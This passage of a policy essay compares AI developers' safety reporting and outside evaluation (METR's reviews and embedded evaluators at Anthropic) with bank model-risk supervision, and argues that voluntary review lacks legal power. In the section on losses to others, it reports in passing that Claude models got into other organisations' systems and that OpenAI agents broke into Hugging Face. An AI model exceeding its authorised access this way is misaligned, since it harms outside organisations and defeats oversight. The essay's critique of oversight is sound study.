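
One objection to warning AI developers about excessive paperwork is that they have the opposite problem from banks, having recently produced very little, and need more documents. In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the model's safety test results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*.

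The documents have since become much longer, but the checking has not kept pace. The misalignment chapter in Anthropic's August report runs to more than 60 pages. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes METR's review of that chapter as relatively lightweight and based solely on the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it made no redactions. A ritual can develop when reports are long and get little independent checking, so the warning still applies. But the objection is right about the remedy, because AI developers have few reviews to drop, while banks could drop thousands of pointless ones.

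### Who benefits from complaints about paperwork

Companies that want fewer rules welcome the argument that rules produce only paperwork. In October 2025, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* described how the AI industry was pushing for a federal law to override state rules, and how industry-funded political committees were preparing to spend on elections. Much of the evidence against SR 11-7 also came from banks and their lobbyists.

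A self-interested complaint can still be true, and bank supervisors eventually conceded part of this one. A critic who wants to replace a questionnaire with a test that a model can fail, or with a reviewer who can delay the model's release, is trying to fix oversight, while one who offers no replacement is probably trying to escape it. The objection is therefore a valid warning about how people will use the banks' experience, but it doesn't show that the experience is irrelevant.

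### Whether empty routines can fill up later

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that developers should adopt rough commitments early and improve them through use, much as they release early versions of a product, because waiting for mature methods could take decades. He thinks critics should pay less attention to a lack of rigour and more to how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions. Karnofsky has since helped to write Anthropic's pilot risk report, so he is partly defending his own work.

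METR's access supports his view. In October 2025 it reviewed a practice report, and a year later it had six people with desks at Anthropic, which has no veto over what they publish. Anthropic probably would not have agreed to the second arrangement without the first. But revisions can also remove substance, as when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and the reviewers' power to delay a release has not grown. A formal routine deserves patience as long as each version gives reviewers more access or power, but much less once revisions only make the documents longer.

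### Losses that fall on other people

JPMorgan's shareholders paid for most of its mistake in 2012. A bank failure can also hurt depositors and the deposit insurance fund, but the bank's owners usually lose their money first. The Claude models in Anthropic's four incidents got into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In an AI catastrophe, most of the victims would have no connection with the developer.

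This objection is right, and it means AI reviewers are in a weaker position than the comparison suggests. A validator can often win an argument by showing that a model will lose the bank money, but a safety researcher may have to ask her company to give up revenue to protect strangers, perhaps while a competitor goes ahead. The company has some selfish reasons to listen, such as the risk of lawsuits and damage to its reputation, but these reflect only part of the harm. If banks sometimes ignored reviewers who were trying to save them money, AI developers will need more outside pressure than banks did.

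### Supervisors with legal powers

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom supervisors place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't ask them to leave. They can demand documents, and their agency can restrict the bank's business. But METR works at Anthropic by invitation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which followed a pilot study of four developers, states that the exercise "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

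Developers that sell in Europe face an authority with powers comparable to a bank supervisor's, the European Commission. Elsewhere the objection holds. Legal powers would not be enough by themselves, as the delays at Silicon Valley Bank showed, but that bank's examiners could at least have ordered it to act. An evaluator who found equally serious problems at a frontier developer could only publish them, with the company's redactions, and would depend on someone at the company agreeing with the findings.
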